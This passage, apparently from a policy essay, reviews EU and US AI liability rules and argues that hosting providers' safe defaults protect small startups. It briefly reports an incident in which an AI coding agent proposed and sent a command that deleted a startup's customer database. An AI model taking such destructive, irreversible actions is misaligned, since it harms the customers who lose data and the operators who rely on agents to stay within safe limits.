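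The Act applies to small firms but makes some concessions to them. They can submit simplified technical documents, and they get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A small firm with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €30,000.

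The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for a replacement after recent accidents with agents. A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. But only individuals can claim compensation under it, and it doesn't cover data used for professional purposes, so the car rental companies that lost their bookings could not have used it.

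*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, while experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents. US contract and negligence law applies to startups of every size, but software contracts often limit damages to a year's fees. A customer paying $200 a month could then recover at most $2,400 for a lost database. Even without a limit, a firm with $200,000 can't pay a $2 million judgment, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it much less reason to be careful than the harm would justify.

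The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Targeted News Service reports that the bill's sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released the text on 2 December 2026. Their announcement of the outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes rules for frontier models, with civil penalties and freedom for states to go further. The liability would therefore fall mainly on companies such as Anthropic, and a startup renting a model would probably owe nothing under that provision. Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after it passed.

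If it had been law in April 2026, PocketOS's customers might have had a claim against Anthropic. It is less clear how a court would have treated the deletion, because Claude proposed it, Cursor's software sent the command, PocketOS's token authorized it and Railway carried it out. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes another bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

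If model suppliers had to pay for accidents, they would have a reason to ask startups about tokens and backups, which their usage rules now mostly don't cover. They might also add contract clauses that pass the cost back to startups. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, would void such clauses. It would also let courts hold developers and the firms using their models jointly liable, with each party's share based on its contribution to the harm.

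The legal scholar Ramakrishnan argues that fear of lawsuits can discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and prefers rules that apply before any harm occurs. A startup founder faces a similar deterrent when a lawyer advises against writing down what went wrong. But the new outside scrutiny is aimed at the largest companies. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, but a ten-person startup has no comparable deadline.

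### Changing the default for everyone

Questionnaires, audits and laws all require someone at the startup to read something and act on it, but a hosting company can protect customers who do neither. When Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API, it protected every customer's volumes from the command that PocketOS's agent had sent, even if the customer had never heard of PocketOS. If one small customer in ten would have turned on an optional delay, making it the default protects ten times as many.

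This is the best reply to the complaint that outside pressure produces only paperwork. It also suits the smallest firms, because a default takes none of their time and stays in place through a bad quarter, a change of staff or a founder's loss of concern about safety. In *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*, a lawyer's commentary on PocketOS, Priebe (2026) puts more of the burden on the customer. He advises firms to deal with a host's dangerous delete command before giving an agent the credentials. That is sound advice, but a firm can follow it only if it knows about the command.

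However, suppliers choose defaults to suit themselves, and Railway changed this one only after a widely reported accident. Defaults can also give agents more freedom, as when Anthropic made automatic approval standard in Claude Code. That may be safer than asking tired people to approve commands, but if Anthropic is wrong, the mistake affects a great many users at once.

Before choosing a hosting company, a founder could open a test account, keep the default settings, create a database with a few made-up records and delete it through the API. The founder could then try to recover the records to see how much protection the company gives customers by default.
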